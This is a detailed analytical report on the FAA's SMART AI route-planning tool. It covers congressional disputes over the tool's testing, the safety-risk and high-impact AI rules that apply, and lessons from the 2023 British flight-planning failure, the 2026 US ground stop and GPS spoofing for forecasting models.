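This is plausible, and it would be a more valuable use of SMART than shortening a flight by 10 minutes. A diversion can delay passengers by hours, and 19 diversions mean extra work for controllers at several airports. But the claim that SMART "could have helped" depends on a forecast that the FAA has not published. The agency could test the claim by running SMART on only the data available that day to see whether it would have predicted the storm's speed in time to act. Planners would also need to know how often the same forecast predicts fast storms that never arrive. If the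 storm was over the airport itself, no route would have helped, and the remedy would have been to hold the flights at their departure airports.

Rebecca Guy, the FAA's chief technology officer, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that SMART's better weather information often shows that flights can use airspace the older system would have ruled out. Wrongly predicting that airspace will be open matters more for safety than wrongly ruling it out. If a route closes unexpectedly, pilots ask to turn away from the storm, often several at once, and controllers must find room for them in airspace that is already crowded. Pilots and controllers can still avoid the weather, so such a mistake need not cause an accident, but it uses up some of their spare attention. A fair test of SMART would therefore count the routes that closed sooner than it predicted as well as the storms it predicted early.

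### What airlines have measured with Flyways

Flyways has a longer record than SMART, though nearly all of it comes from Alaska Airlines. In a six-month trial in 2020, the software found a way to save distance and fuel on 64% of the airline's mainline flights, and dispatchers accepted 32% of its recommendations. If it made one recommendation for each of those flights, Flyways changed about one mainline flight in five. Alaska's dispatchers accepted a much smaller share of recommendations than the managers in Atlanta did, perhaps because nobody had filtered them beforehand.

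The airline reported savings of 5.3 minutes per flight and 480,000 gallons of fuel in total. Popular Science's *Alaska Airlines is using artificial intelligence to craft flight plans* describes the 5.3 minutes as the average difference between the software's routes and those designed by people. If that average covers only the accepted routes, the saving across all mainline flights was closer to one minute.

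At the FAA's ratio of about 8 gallons per minute, 480,000 gallons would correspond to roughly 11,000 flights, or about 60 a day, while SMART averaged 3.6 a day.

Fuel savings don't seem to have grown much since the trial. When Fortune (2021) covered it, Alaska expected savings to rise as flying recovered from the pandemic and more dispatchers used the tool. The trial's savings were equivalent to 960,000 gallons a year, and Rose reports that Alaska now estimates roughly a million. That is about 0.13% of the 750 million gallons Alaska burned annually before the pandemic. Dispatchers may have learned the better routes and begun to file them unprompted, which would shrink the measured savings without making the tool less useful. Alaska also says Flyways has saved tens of thousands of flight hours. If that is an annual figure too, each hour saved would account for at most 100 gallons, compared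 with 480 in the FAA's figures. The hours therefore probably cover several years or use a different baseline.

Delta and United have also worked with ASI, which makes SMART's effect harder to measure. A dispatcher using Flyways might have found the same gap in the storm without a suggestion from the FAA. SMART is therefore likely to add less at these airlines than at airlines without such a tool.

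Alaska's results also don't transfer easily to the whole country. One airline can treat the rest of the traffic as fixed, because moving a few of its flights barely affects congestion. The FAA can't assume this once it makes suggestions to every airline. At a spacing of 20 miles, a gap in a line of storms lets through about 24 aircraft an hour. If SMART recommended the gap to 40 flights in the same hour because it was the fastest route for each, 16 would have to wait or turn back.

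## The dispute over how SMART was tested, and what United States rules require

The FAA could replay past storms to measure how often SMART would send too many flights through the same gap. It has published no such test, and House Democrats have been asking since September what testing it did before putting the tool into use. The government's main answer is that SMART only helps with planning and that people make every decision. This seems to be true, but it doesn't show whether the FAA assessed how a bad plan could affect a controller's workload.

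### The government's case

At the launch, the FAA said that SMART could not take control of an aircraft or replace a controller. MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports* reported that FAA staff would review every recommendation and that local leaders could accept or decline it. Phillip Buckendorf, chief executive of the tool's maker, ASI, made the same case to KUNR, comparing SMART to a chess aid that looks four or five moves ahead and leaves the player to choose. He attributed much of the scepticism to unfamiliarity and invited critics to see the software.

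According to Davis, officials say SMART went through phased operational trials, staff training and assessments before it expanded beyond the Washington region. The FAA launched SMART on 21 September and extended it to Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville in October, so any live trials before the expansion lasted at most 40 days. The officials' statement doesn't make clear what the FAA tested before the launch.

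FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford gave two more arguments at a House hearing on 1 December, MeriTalk reported. He said the FAA had embedded a safety officer in the project and had expanded SMART because people in the industry wanted to try it on routes outside the capital region. Their requests show demand for the tool but are not evidence that it was ready.

### What House Democrats asked for

The objections began on launch day with Rep. Don Beyer's *Beyer Calls For Suspension Of AI System Deployed By FAA* (2026). Beyer's Virginia district includes Reagan National Airport, where a collision between an airliner and a military helicopter killed 67 people in January 2025. He had heard that day that nobody had consulted controllers about SMART's design or trained them to use it. He wanted the FAA to suspend the tool until controllers' feedback and independent stress tests established "beyond doubt"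 that it was safe, a standard no test could meet. Graham (2026) reports in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* that a conversation with Bedford later eased some of Beyer's worries.

Beyer still helped to lead a letter on 9 October in which more than two dozen House Democrats asked the FAA to pause SMART (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). They accepted that air traffic control needs modernising, but said several sources had told them that front-line safety staff learned of the launch only days ahead, or not at all. They asked whether anyone had waived or shortened a review to meet the launch date, and how SMART performs in severe weather, with degraded data or during an outage. They also asked how the FAA would judge the planned 90-day evaluation, and requested answers by 19 October.

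On 13 October, 23 Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine SMART and FMDS, the larger flow system it belongs to. As MeriTalk reported, they want auditors to review the FAA's safety risk assessments, its performance standards and its plans for testing, certification and monitoring. In the request, which sets no deadline, they also ask why the FAA started in crowded airspace instead of somewhere simpler.

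Ryan noted that the FAA's announcement of national use on 10 November did not address the questions about testing and training. On 24 November, 24 House Democrats wrote again, objecting that the expansion came 50 days into the 90-day period. They said they had received no substantive information proving that the FAA had validated the system before expanding its use. They asked the FAA to provide by 30 November the validation data and the backup arrangements for a SMART failure. That gave the agency six days, including Thanksgiving. The FAA declined to comment to CNA and said it would respond to the lawmakers directly.

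The November letter also cites reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who raised safety concerns about the pace of the rollout. Neither CNA nor AVweb identifies an employee or describes a specific act of retaliation. If the allegation is true, it would weaken the FAA's evidence on safety, because front-line staff are often the first to notice a hazard and may not report it if they expect punishment.

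The lawmakers also said that the nationwide ground stop of 13 November, three days after the expansion, had damaged public confidence. WBJB's *FAA issues nationwide ground stop for all U.S. airports* (2026) reports that ASI denied that its software or its connection to FAA systems had caused the stop. The FAA has also ruled out SMART as the cause.

Everyone who signed these letters belongs to the party opposing the administration, which may explain some of the language. But many of the questions are specific, and the FAA could answer several by releasing documents it normally produces under its own procedures.

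### Controllers and airlines

The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, said at the launch that it had played no part in SMART's design, testing or implementation and could not speak to its effect on the workforce, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). This supports the complaint about consultation, but the union did not call SMART unsafe. The FAA maintains that SMART has no role in directing aircraft and does not change controllers' procedures. Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the transportation committee, disputed this in his remarks for the December hearing. He argued that if the FAA were right, aviation labour groups should be telling Congress the same thing, but they were telling it the opposite.

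The complaint about training is harder to judge because "front-line staff" covers people with different jobs. A controller who never sees SMART may need little training in it, but a local traffic manager who has to accept or reject its suggestions needs to know when its forecasts are unreliable. Public accounts don't show how much training those managers had before 21 September.

Dave Riley, a retired FAA controller, told WWNO that he didn't expect SMART to endanger aircraft, because controllers would still keep them apart. He also doubted that it would do much to relieve the controller shortage. The FAA is thousands of controllers short of full staffing, and many work mandatory overtime. Short staffing would also make it harder to split a sector that a bad recommendation had overloaded.

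Airlines praised SMART in public, but some were less happy in private. ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool* reports that United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, saw potential for far fewer delays and cancellations in bad weather, and that Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, described his airline as actively involved in development. Beyer and the signatories of the October letter cite a Politico report of 18 September about airlines' panic at the hasty launch, in which industry officials doubted the tool was ready to transform flight operations immediately.

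That doubt seems to be more about usefulness than safety. Airlines also have a commercial reason to be wary, because Bedford told a Senate hearing that the FAA should manage traffic instead of relying on airlines to schedule however they want.

### Safety risk management and the in-service decision

The Air Traffic Organization, the part of the FAA that runs air traffic services, has a standard process for assessing changes that might affect safety. Staff describe the change and list its hazards, the conditions that could lead to harm. A panel then rates each hazard's worst credible outcome for severity, from minimal to catastrophic, and for likelihood, from frequent to extremely improbable. Together the ratings determine the level of risk. If the risk is too high, the panel has to find mitigations, measures that make the outcome less likely or less severe. It then estimates the risk that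 remains and plans how to monitor it. Managers sign the document, and those responsible for the service accept the remaining risk.

A panel can also conclude that a change creates no new hazard and record why. The FAA may have done this for SMART on the grounds that the tool is separate from controllers' systems. The lawmakers asked in October whether a signed document exists and requested a copy.

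They also asked whether the FAA had made a formal in-service decision before 21 September. In the agency's acquisition process, this decision approves a new system for operational use and normally follows trials at a first site. The FAA could therefore argue that the use of SMART at Washington was the trial and needed no such decision. That argument would be much weaker after 10 November, with SMART in use for the airspace of all 22 en route centres.

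The lawmakers also wanted to know whether the Air Traffic Organization or the Transportation Department's leadership had set the launch date. The department has publicly promised an autumn launch, which gives it a reason to hurry its safety reviewers.

### When federal rules treat AI as high-impact

Memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, sets extra requirements for "high-impact" AI. This category includes AI in "traffic control systems and other systems controlling physical transit", as quoted in the U.S. House of Representatives letter. Agencies must test such a system before deployment, complete an impact assessment with independent review, and train its operators sufficiently. According to the letter, an agency that decides a system is not high-impact, or waives one of the practices, must put that decision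 in writing.

The memorandum's general test is whether an AI system's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects, including effects on safety. The Transportation Department could argue that SMART suggests routes and doesn't control anything, but the right classification depends partly on how staff use the tool. A manager who approves nearly every reroute because two other offices have already looked at it is probably relying mainly on SMART, while one who checks each reroute against separate weather data is not. The FAA would need records of how staff use SMART to defend its classification.

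| Requirement or safeguard | What is publicly known |
|---|---|
| Signed safety risk management document | Not known whether one exists |
| In-service decision | Not known whether the FAA made one |
| Decision on whether SMART is high-impact AI | Not known |
| Testing before deployment | Officials describe phased trials before the expansion; tests before 21 September not known |
| Impact assessment with independent review | Not known |
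| Operator training | Officials say it came before the expansion; lawmakers' sources describe little or none before the launch |
| Staff can reject a recommendation | Yes; Atlanta managers turned down 8 of 58 in one day |

The FAA may have met every requirement in the table but not released the files. The power to reject a recommendation is the only item with evidence from outside the government, namely Delta's Atlanta figures.

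### A missed storm and an overloaded sector

The safety process would have to examine hazards such as an inaccurate storm forecast. Suppose a sector can handle 15 aircraft at once, and ten are due at the busiest moment. SMART predicts that a line of storms to the north will stay there, and recommends a shorter route through the sector for four more flights, which would make 14. But the storms move faster than predicted and close the northern routes, so another six flights turn into the sector, leaving the controller with 20 aircraft.

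Without SMART's recommendation, the sector would have had 16 flights, so the storm alone would have caused a slight overload. The four reroutes raise the number of pairs of flights that might conflict from 120 to 190. A single forecasting error both hid the six flights that were about to arrive and made the sector look like a good place to send more.

The worst possible outcome is a mid-air collision, which counts as catastrophic. It would happen only if the controller missed a conflict and the later protections also failed, including the ground alert, TCAS and the pilots' lookout. A panel might therefore decide that the worst credible outcome is a loss of separation that somebody corrects in time, and give it a lower severity. Assessing both outcomes, each with its own likelihood, would be safer because the result would depend less on what the panel finds credible.

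The SMART office, the Command Center and the local traffic manager all review the four reroutes and could stop them before they cause trouble. The airline's dispatcher also reviews them, but mainly to check whether the route suits that one flight, and may not know how full the sector is. If each of the three FAA reviewers misses one bad recommendation in ten, and their mistakes are independent, one in 1,000 gets past all three. But if they all look at the same storm forecast, the second and third reviewers will probably miss errors the first missed. If the first still misses one in ten, but the second and third each miss nine in ten of the errors that reach them, about one in 12 gets through.

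A live radar picture of the storm would therefore help more than another person looking at SMART's forecast. The FAA could require the local manager to check current radar just before releasing a reroute. It could also cap the number of SMART reroutes into a single sector. A cap of two would still leave the controller in this example with 18 aircraft, which is too many. The supervisor would therefore also need someone available to split the sector.

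### What 180 reroutes show about likelihood

To estimate how often this hazard leads to a loss of separation, a panel has to multiply several probabilities. Suppose SMART badly underestimates a storm in one reroute out of 20, reviewers miss one in 12 of those errors, one in ten of the resulting reroutes overloads a sector, and a controller loses separation in one overload out of 1,000. That gives one loss of separation in 2.4 million reroutes. With independent reviewers, it would be one in 200 million. These numbers are invented to illustrate how much the risk depends on whether the reviewers have their own information.

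The FAA could find the real probabilities, or at least narrow them down. By recording each forecast, decision and result, it could measure how often storms change faster than SMART predicts, how well the reviewers catch errors and how often reroutes add to an overload. Losses of separation are too rare to count in a short trial, so the FAA would have to estimate the last probability from simulations with controllers and from past incidents.

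Live use has produced little evidence so far. The FAA reported 180 reroutes in SMART's first 50 days and hasn't said whether any of them contributed to an overload. Suppose none did. If the true rate were one in 60, the chance of seeing none in 180 would still be about 5%:

(59/60)^180 ≈ 0.05.

A record with no overloads would therefore rule out only overload rates above about one in 60 reroutes, at the usual 95% confidence level. At 200 reroutes a day, that rate would mean more than three overloads a day. To rule out rates above one in 10,000, the FAA would need about 30,000 reroutes without an overload, which would take 23 years at 3.6 a day.

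The same arithmetic weakens the lawmakers' complaint about the FAA's expansion on day 50 of the 90-day evaluation. The expansion looks bad and may have broken a commitment, but 40 more days of limited use would have added little evidence about rare failures. At that pace, the full 90 days would have produced about 324 reroutes, enough to rule out only failure rates above one in 108. The evaluation was also due to run from 21 September to 20 December, so it would have missed the summer thunderstorms that matter most for this hazard.

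The stronger complaint is the lack of published tests from before the launch. Running SMART on data from several past summers would have tested thousands of recommendations without adding traffic to any sector, although it couldn't have shown how managers would respond.

### Is a planning tool safety-critical?

SMART is less critical than a conflict alert. If it stops working, managers can go back to the older flow system, and controllers' displays and alerts are unaffected. Several people would also have to miss a bad recommendation before it took effect, and they usually have minutes or hours to catch it. In its first 50 days, before national use began, SMART helped with only 3.6 reroutes a day, so few controllers can have noticed its effects.

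SMART can still affect safety. Flow management exists partly to protect controllers from overload, so a tool that changes flows can weaken that protection. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy promised that SMART would reduce stress on controllers, but if its recommendations can lower their workload, bad ones can also raise it. FedScoop reported at the launch that the tool was not meant to improve safety. The FAA, however, says in its fact sheet that controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft separated and that "SMART helps them do that."

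The fact sheet also lists new capacity for airlines, cargo operators and new kinds of aircraft among SMART's benefits. If the FAA uses that capacity to schedule more flights, an outage or a run of bad forecasts would leave controllers with more traffic than planners would have accepted without the tool. The lawmakers' question about backup arrangements will therefore probably matter more in a few years than it does now.

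SMART needs an assessment of hazards like the missed storm, and the FAA should repeat that assessment as the number of reroutes grows. SMART probably doesn't need the level of proof that the FAA would demand of software that issues instructions to aircraft. Controllers keep authority over separation, but that doesn't replace the hazard assessment, because it doesn't reduce the number of aircraft they have to separate.

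### Could SMART hallucinate?

In their request to the GAO, House Democrats warned that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information". "Hallucinate" usually describes a language model writing something fluent but false, such as a notice about a runway closure that never happened. Officials describe SMART as predictive AI, which produces forecasts and suggested routes, and if those are its only outputs, it can't invent such a notice.

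A forecasting model can still give a wrong forecast with high confidence. A manager who trusts an overconfident forecast about a gap in a storm could make the same bad decision as one who believed an invented notice. But forecasts are easier to test than a language model's statements, because engineers can compare thousands of forecasts with what happened, while somebody has to check the statements one at a time.

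The word "predictive" also describes a system's output, not necessarily its components. The delay model for Incheon Airport outputs only a number of minutes, but it has a language model at its core. MeriTalk's October report lists air traffic control communications among SMART's data streams. If these include radio speech, the system may have to turn it into text, and speech-recognition software sometimes produces words nobody spoke. A false report of a closed runway could then enter the forecast as data. There is no public evidence that SMART works this way. The FAA could settle this by answering the lawmakers' question about which AI models it uses.

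### The hearing and the question of responsibility

At the hearing on 1 December, a day after the deadline in the latest letter, Representative Hank Johnson asked Bedford which benchmarks had shown that SMART was ready to expand. Bedford mentioned the embedded safety officer and the tool's separation from controllers' systems but named no benchmark. MeriTalk's account of the hearing doesn't mention a written reply to the letters.

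A safety officer is a real safeguard if they can delay an expansion or withdraw a type of recommendation, but may have little influence on a launch date if they only advise the project team. Either way, an officer embedded in the project is unlikely to count as an independent reviewer.

A useful benchmark would be a number fixed in advance. For example, the FAA could require that gaps given a 90% chance of staying open stay open about 90% of the time, and that accepted reroutes push sectors over their limits no more often than ordinary reroutes do. It could then decide on each expansion by comparing the results with those benchmarks.

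FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* reported that Representative April McClain Delaney, who led the October letter, also wants the FAA to explain who is accountable when something goes wrong. AVweb's *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool* reported that the lawmakers asked how the FAA would assign responsibility if a recommendation contributed to a safety incident. Saying that a human decides only partly answers that question when three FAA offices and an airline have approved the same reroute.

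After an incident, investigators would need to know what the forecast was at the time, who approved the reroute, and what information each of those people had. The lawmakers asked whether the FAA's National Traffic Management Log, or a similar system, records SMART's recommendations and whether staff accepted or overrode them. They also asked whether controllers and traffic managers can still override a recommendation once local leaders have accepted it. In the missed-storm example, the controller or a traffic manager might be the first to see that the forecast was wrong, after the local leaders had already approved the four reroutes.

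## Missing, delayed and false data: the British failure of 2023 and the American failure of 2026

On 28 August 2023, British flight-planning software processed a single valid flight plan incorrectly and stopped passing plans to controllers. On 13 November 2026, a new network device in Arkansas disrupted radar and radio data at most en route centres in the United States. Machine learning caused neither failure, but forecasting models depend on the same kinds of flight plans, radar tracks and communication lines. Interference with satellite navigation can be harder to notice than either failure, because an aircraft may transmit a wrong position that looks normal.

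### One flight plan and two places called DVL

NATS, which runs most of Britain's air traffic control, receives flight plans from EUROCONTROL. Its FPRSA-R software picks out the British part of each route and converts it for an older system that supplies data to controllers' workstations. At 08:32 on 28 August, a public holiday and one of the busiest days of the year, FPRSA-R received the plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The plan met international standards, according to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

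EUROCONTROL's computers had added extra waypoints (named points along a route) to the plan, as they normally do. FPRSA-R found where the flight would enter British airspace and then searched for the point where it would leave. It ruled out two candidates because they were not in the plan the airline had filed. The next candidate was DVL, the code for Deauville in northern France. DVL was also in the filed plan, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software treated the two as the same place, so it put the flight's exit from British airspace long before its entry.

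FPRSA-R detected that this was impossible and stopped processing to keep false data from reaching controllers. The backup took over, handled the same plan the same way, and stopped too, all in about 20 seconds.

More than 3,000 waypoints around the world share a code with another waypoint, so a duplicate alone was not unusual. NATS found that the failure required six features of the plan to occur together. NATS had asked for software that could handle duplicate codes, but the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, left out the logic to do so, and testing didn't reveal the omission.

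FPRSA-R had processed more than 15 million plans since 2018 without such a failure. By the arithmetic applied earlier to SMART's reroutes, that record rules out only failure rates above about one in 5 million plans. At roughly 3 million plans a year, the system could still fail once every 20 months.

Much of that record also came from different code. In June 2024 NATS discovered that the original 2018 software would have sent the Paris plan to staff for manual handling and continued processing the others. It included a check for nonsensical results, which NATS hadn't known about. The supplier substantially rewrote the software in 2021, and the new version lacked the check. Retraining a forecasting model creates a similar problem, because the old model's record is only weak evidence of how the new one will perform.

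### Six hours without automatic processing

| Local time | Event | Flights allowed per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 08:32 | Both systems stop and staff start entering data by hand | No special limit |
| 08:59 | On-site engineers try restarting the software | No special limit |
| 10:12 | NATS calls in a specialist who is supporting them from home | No special limit |
| 11:00 | Restrictions begin | 360 |
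| 11:47 | The specialist arrives | 360 |
| 12:30 | NATS tightens the restrictions | 60 |
| 12:39 | NATS contacts the supplier | 60 |
| 12:58 | The supplier explains how to isolate the plan | 60 |
| 13:00 | NATS tightens the restrictions again | 30 |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes | 30 |
| 15:24 | NATS begins to lift the restrictions | Rising |
| 18:03 | The last restrictions end | No special limit |

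Restarting FPRSA-R couldn't work because the message system that feeds it keeps each plan in a queue until FPRSA-R confirms that the plan has been processed. No confirmation came for the Paris plan, so the message system sent it again after every restart and FPRSA-R stopped again. Engineers had paused new messages, but they didn't realise that this one was waiting in a separate queue. The error log recorded an error but didn't identify the plan.

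Engineers at each level tried the standard remedies before calling the next level. The supplier's engineers told NATS how to isolate the plan only 19 minutes after the first call began, before they knew why it had caused the failure. Calling them two hours earlier might have saved most of that time.

Meanwhile, staff had seven terminals for entering flight plans by hand. They could enter about 60 plans an hour, compared with the 700 to 800 that the software handled at busy times. The controllers' system held four hours of flight data, which kept traffic moving at first, but the data became less accurate as flights changed their routes, heights and departure times. Staff therefore concentrated on updating the data for flights already in the air. NATS told the Civil Aviation Authority's review panel that storing more data wouldn't have helped much, because after about two hours there would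 be too many changes to enter by hand.

The panel found no reports of safety incidents resulting from the failure. Cancellations affected about 300,000 passengers, delays of more than three hours affected another 95,000, and at least 300,000 had shorter delays. The total cost, which fell on passengers and airlines, was probably £75 million to £100 million. Airlines and airports complained that they had heard about the problem too late to prepare. NATS's first conference call with them began more than three hours after the failure, and some smaller airports learned about the problem from the news.

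### Why the backup failed too

A common-mode failure occurs when a single cause disables both a system and its backup. NATS had put its main and backup systems in separate rooms with separate power supplies and data feeds, but both ran the same software on the same type of hardware. This arrangement protects against a broken power supply but not against a software error.

When a flight plan exposes an error in software shared by the primary and backup systems, the backup is certain to fail if it receives that plan. A second identical backup would have delayed the British shutdown by only a few seconds. Backups are more useful when failures are unrelated. If the primary and backup are each out of action 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, both will be out of action together only 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year.

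NATS could have commissioned different software for the backup, as it does for its radar and radio systems. It told the panel that the main obstacle was the cost of developing, integrating and checking a second program. Neither NATS nor the supplier knew of any other air traffic organisation that uses different software to back up flight-plan processing. It would be cheaper to prevent the backup from receiving the message that has just stopped the main system. The supplier agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have included this precaution.

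Forecasting tools that share a data feed have the same weakness, as SMART and the airlines' Flyways software may.

### Stopping safely or setting one plan aside

NATS defended the decision to make the software stop completely, arguing that a false route on a controller's screen could be dangerous and that the software could not tell whether one plan was faulty or many were. The supplier added that the system must not lose messages, because later ones may amend earlier ones, and an amendment to a missing plan could produce a corrupt record.

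These are good reasons not to discard a plan silently, but they don't justify letting one bad plan stop all the others. After long discussions, the panel concluded that the design should have included something like a quarantine. In its preliminary report, quoted by Computer Weekly, NATS also accepted that removing the one message would have been better. The 2018 software could do this, which further weakens NATS's case.

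A quarantine would have to hold the faulty plan and any later messages about the same flight. It would also have to alert staff, or an aircraft could arrive without the controller having its details. The software could be set to stop completely if too many plans failed at once, since that would suggest a fault in the software itself. The limit could be no higher than the number of failed plans staff can enter by hand. If staff can enter 60 plans an hour and 800 arrive in that time, they can handle failures in at most 7.5% of plans, and only if they have no other data to enter.

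A traffic forecast can follow the same principle. If software can't interpret one flight's route, it can forecast the rest and display "39 flights, one not included". A manager can then look up the missing flight instead of losing the whole forecast.

### A new device in Arkansas

The FAA's telecommunications network carries radar data and radio calls between remote sites and control centres. L3Harris, the contractor that runs it, has been moving its connections from copper wires to fibre-optic cables. The work includes replacing routers, which direct data through the network. The old routers date from 2001, and the FAA said it should have replaced them in 2006, according to The Korea Times' *US probes why a router installation sparked mass flight grounding* (2026).

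On Friday 13 November an L3Harris technician was installing a new device at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern, connection attempts began flooding the network at about 200 to 250 a second. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reports that the FAA found these attempts overwhelmed older equipment. Data became unstable at 17 of the 22 en route centres and at several units that handle aircraft near airports.

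Some of the controllers' radar feeds and radio frequencies kept working, while others cut in and out. The Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide ground* (2026) reports that the interruptions affected both primary and backup lines. As in Britain, the backups shared a fault with the primary systems, but this time it was a flooded network instead of a software error.

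The FAA ordered a nationwide ground stop because it couldn't identify the cause of the failure, according to The Korea Times' *US aviation shutdown blamed on L3 Harris installed router* (2026). About 3,500 aircraft were already flying, and controllers had to land them using the equipment that still worked. With departures paused, the number of aircraft depending on unreliable data fell with every landing.

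The network stabilised after L3Harris blocked traffic from El Dorado and from a radar site at Amarillo, Texas, where it had replaced a router three weeks earlier. Technicians also switched off a broadcasting function on about 60 similar devices as a precaution. As in Britain, engineers restored service by isolating the source before anyone could fully explain the fault. Flights resumed at 8:15 p.m., but the stop disrupted more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers over three days, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop*.

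### What the FAA and the companies say caused it

Bryan Bedford gave the FAA's fullest account at the House hearing on 1 December. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports that a technician had tried and failed to install the device on 21 October. When the technician returned on 13 November, the main fibre line had an unnoticed fault, and the device couldn't configure itself properly. Bedford said the technician "ultimately forced it through", which set off a flood of signals through a backup copper line.

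L3Harris (2026) blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre. It has asked the manufacturer, Juniper Networks, which belongs to Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), to modify the software. HPE says its device worked as configured, and its chief executive has said the device was not a router but a "Circuit to Packet platform", which carries older types of connection over a modern data network.

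Much of this could be true at once. A device can work as configured when the configuration is wrong, and a faulty line could expose an incompatibility that earlier installations had not. The parties disagree mostly about who was responsible, and all have an interest in the answer. L3Harris and HPE have reputations to protect, and the government is using the failure to support a request for $50 billion to modernise air traffic control.

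None of these explanations fully accounts for how one site could disrupt 17 centres. Bedford acknowledged a vulnerability in the system and promised to fix it and to supervise the contractor more closely, according to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). At the time of the hearing, the FAA was still evaluating its root-cause analysis, which it called preliminary. The cause matters for the rest of the upgrade, which covers more than 3,600 routers. L3Harris had told lawmakers that it had installed 400 of them but that only 69 were operating.

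The network has had similar trouble before. A failure in 2009 began when the contractor installed a replacement router with a configuration error, according to eWeek's *FAA Issues Post-Mortem Report on Flight-Plan System Failure*. The failure disrupted flight-plan processing, and hundreds of pilots had to submit their plans by email or fax. In September 2025 several telecommunications failures hit the unit that handles aircraft around Dallas. AviationPros' *Texas Router Installed by L3Harris Probed in FAA Ground Stop Investigation* reports that the FAA later said L3Harris had failed to make sure the backups worked.

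The FAA also plans to review when contractors do such work. The fault would still have appeared if the device had been installed at night, but far fewer aircraft would have been flying.

### Positions that are wrong but look normal

On 13 November controllers could see that data was dropping out, but they may have no such sign when interference affects the satellite-based positions that aircraft broadcast. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals with radio noise, so the position usually disappears or the aircraft reports that it is unreliable. Spoofing replaces the signals with counterfeit ones, which can cause the aircraft's receiver to calculate a precise but false position.

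The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the airline association IATA announced in June 2025 that losses of GPS signal had risen by 220% between 2021 and 2024. That figure measures missing data better than false data, because a receiver that accepts a false signal may not record a loss.

If spoofing shifts an aircraft's reported position 12 nautical miles east, a traffic manager may count the flight in the wrong sector or expect it to enter a sector a minute and a half early or late. A controller could see two aircraft as 14 miles apart when they are only 2 miles apart, less than the 5-mile minimum. The aircraft also broadcasts a measure of the position's accuracy, but it derives this largely from the same signals, so the measure may still indicate good accuracy.

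Radar provides an independent check on an aircraft's broadcast position because it measures the aircraft's distance and direction from the ground. Software can compare the two positions and flag a difference larger than the normal error. It can also flag impossible jumps, such as an aircraft that seems to move 12 miles in ten seconds. A spoofer who shifts the position by a tenth of a mile at a time could avoid the check for jumps, but the comparison with radar would still reveal the growing difference.

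The pilot may not be able to confirm the aircraft's position independently, because the cockpit display may use the same false position. Ground stations can also locate an aircraft by comparing when its signal reaches each of them, but some of these stations set their clocks by satellite, so interference could affect them too. EASA advises air traffic services to keep ground-based navigation aids working, which gives pilots another way to find their position. TCAS should still be able to measure the distance to nearby aircraft, because it interrogates them directly.

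Controllers may have nothing to compare a broadcast with over oceans and remote areas without radar. If they suspect spoofing there, they can leave more room between aircraft, which reduces capacity.

### What a forecasting model does with bad data

Most forecasting models will produce a forecast even when part of their input is missing. Boosted decision trees, which EUROCONTROL's PETA system uses, can usually send a blank value down a default branch. A neural network needs a number in every position, so engineers often fill gaps with an average or the last known value. This tends to pull the forecast towards an ordinary day, which is least helpful when conditions are unusual.

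The data can also omit whole aircraft. Suppose a sector can take 40 flights an hour and 44 are on their way, but the loss of a radar feed removes ten of them from the input. A model that adds up aircraft, as AeroSense does, may forecast 34. The manager would see a forecast below the limit while the controller was about to receive too many aircraft with unreliable radar. Comparing radar tracks with active flight plans would reveal the ten missing flights. The software could then show a range of 34 to 44, so the manager would know that the sector might exceed its limit.

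Stale data requires a different check because nothing appears to be missing. An aircraft flying at 480 knots travels 40 nautical miles in five minutes. A position that old hardly affects a forecast six hours ahead, but it makes an alert meant to warn of a conflict two minutes ahead useless. Each item therefore needs a time stamp, and each tool needs its own limit on how old its data can be. The time stamp has to record when the radar measured the position, not when the message arrived, because a congested network can deliver old data that looks new.

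Unstable feeds can make an aircraft disappear from the data and return, and software may then count it twice. Two sources may also report different positions for the same aircraft. If the positions are 12 miles apart and the software averages them, it shows the aircraft where neither source reported it. It is safer to mark the position as disputed, exclude the aircraft from conflict predictions until another source resolves the discrepancy, and tell the controller that the tool isn't checking that aircraft.

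False data is harder for a model to detect than missing or delayed data. The check described earlier, which warns when an input is unlike the training data, can fail because a spoofed aircraft may have an ordinary speed, height and position. Retraining the model on more data of the same kind wouldn't help, because only an independent measurement can show that the aircraft is somewhere else.

### Refusing to predict and falling back to people

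When these checks fail, a tool can withhold its forecast. This is safer than showing a wrong forecast with high confidence, but the British failure shows why the tool should withhold as little as possible. If one sector's radar feed is down, the software can withhold that sector's forecast and keep the others. A manager can still use a range of 34 to 44, but a range of 10 to 60 is probably too wide to be worth showing.

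The refusal also has to be obvious. When a system is in degraded mode, operating with some data or functions missing, its display should show which ones are missing and since when. A blank forecast prompts a manager to look elsewhere, but a conflict alert is silent both when it has stopped working and when it has found no conflicts, so a controller can easily mistake a failure for safety. The Überlingen collision of 2002 illustrates this danger.

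When the automatic system fails, the fallback includes cutting traffic to a level people can handle without it. NATS calculated that manual entry at 80% of the software's capacity would require about 200 extra staff and cost £10.75 million a year, and it expected more typing errors. The Civil Aviation Authority's panel accepted that the extra staffing was not justified.

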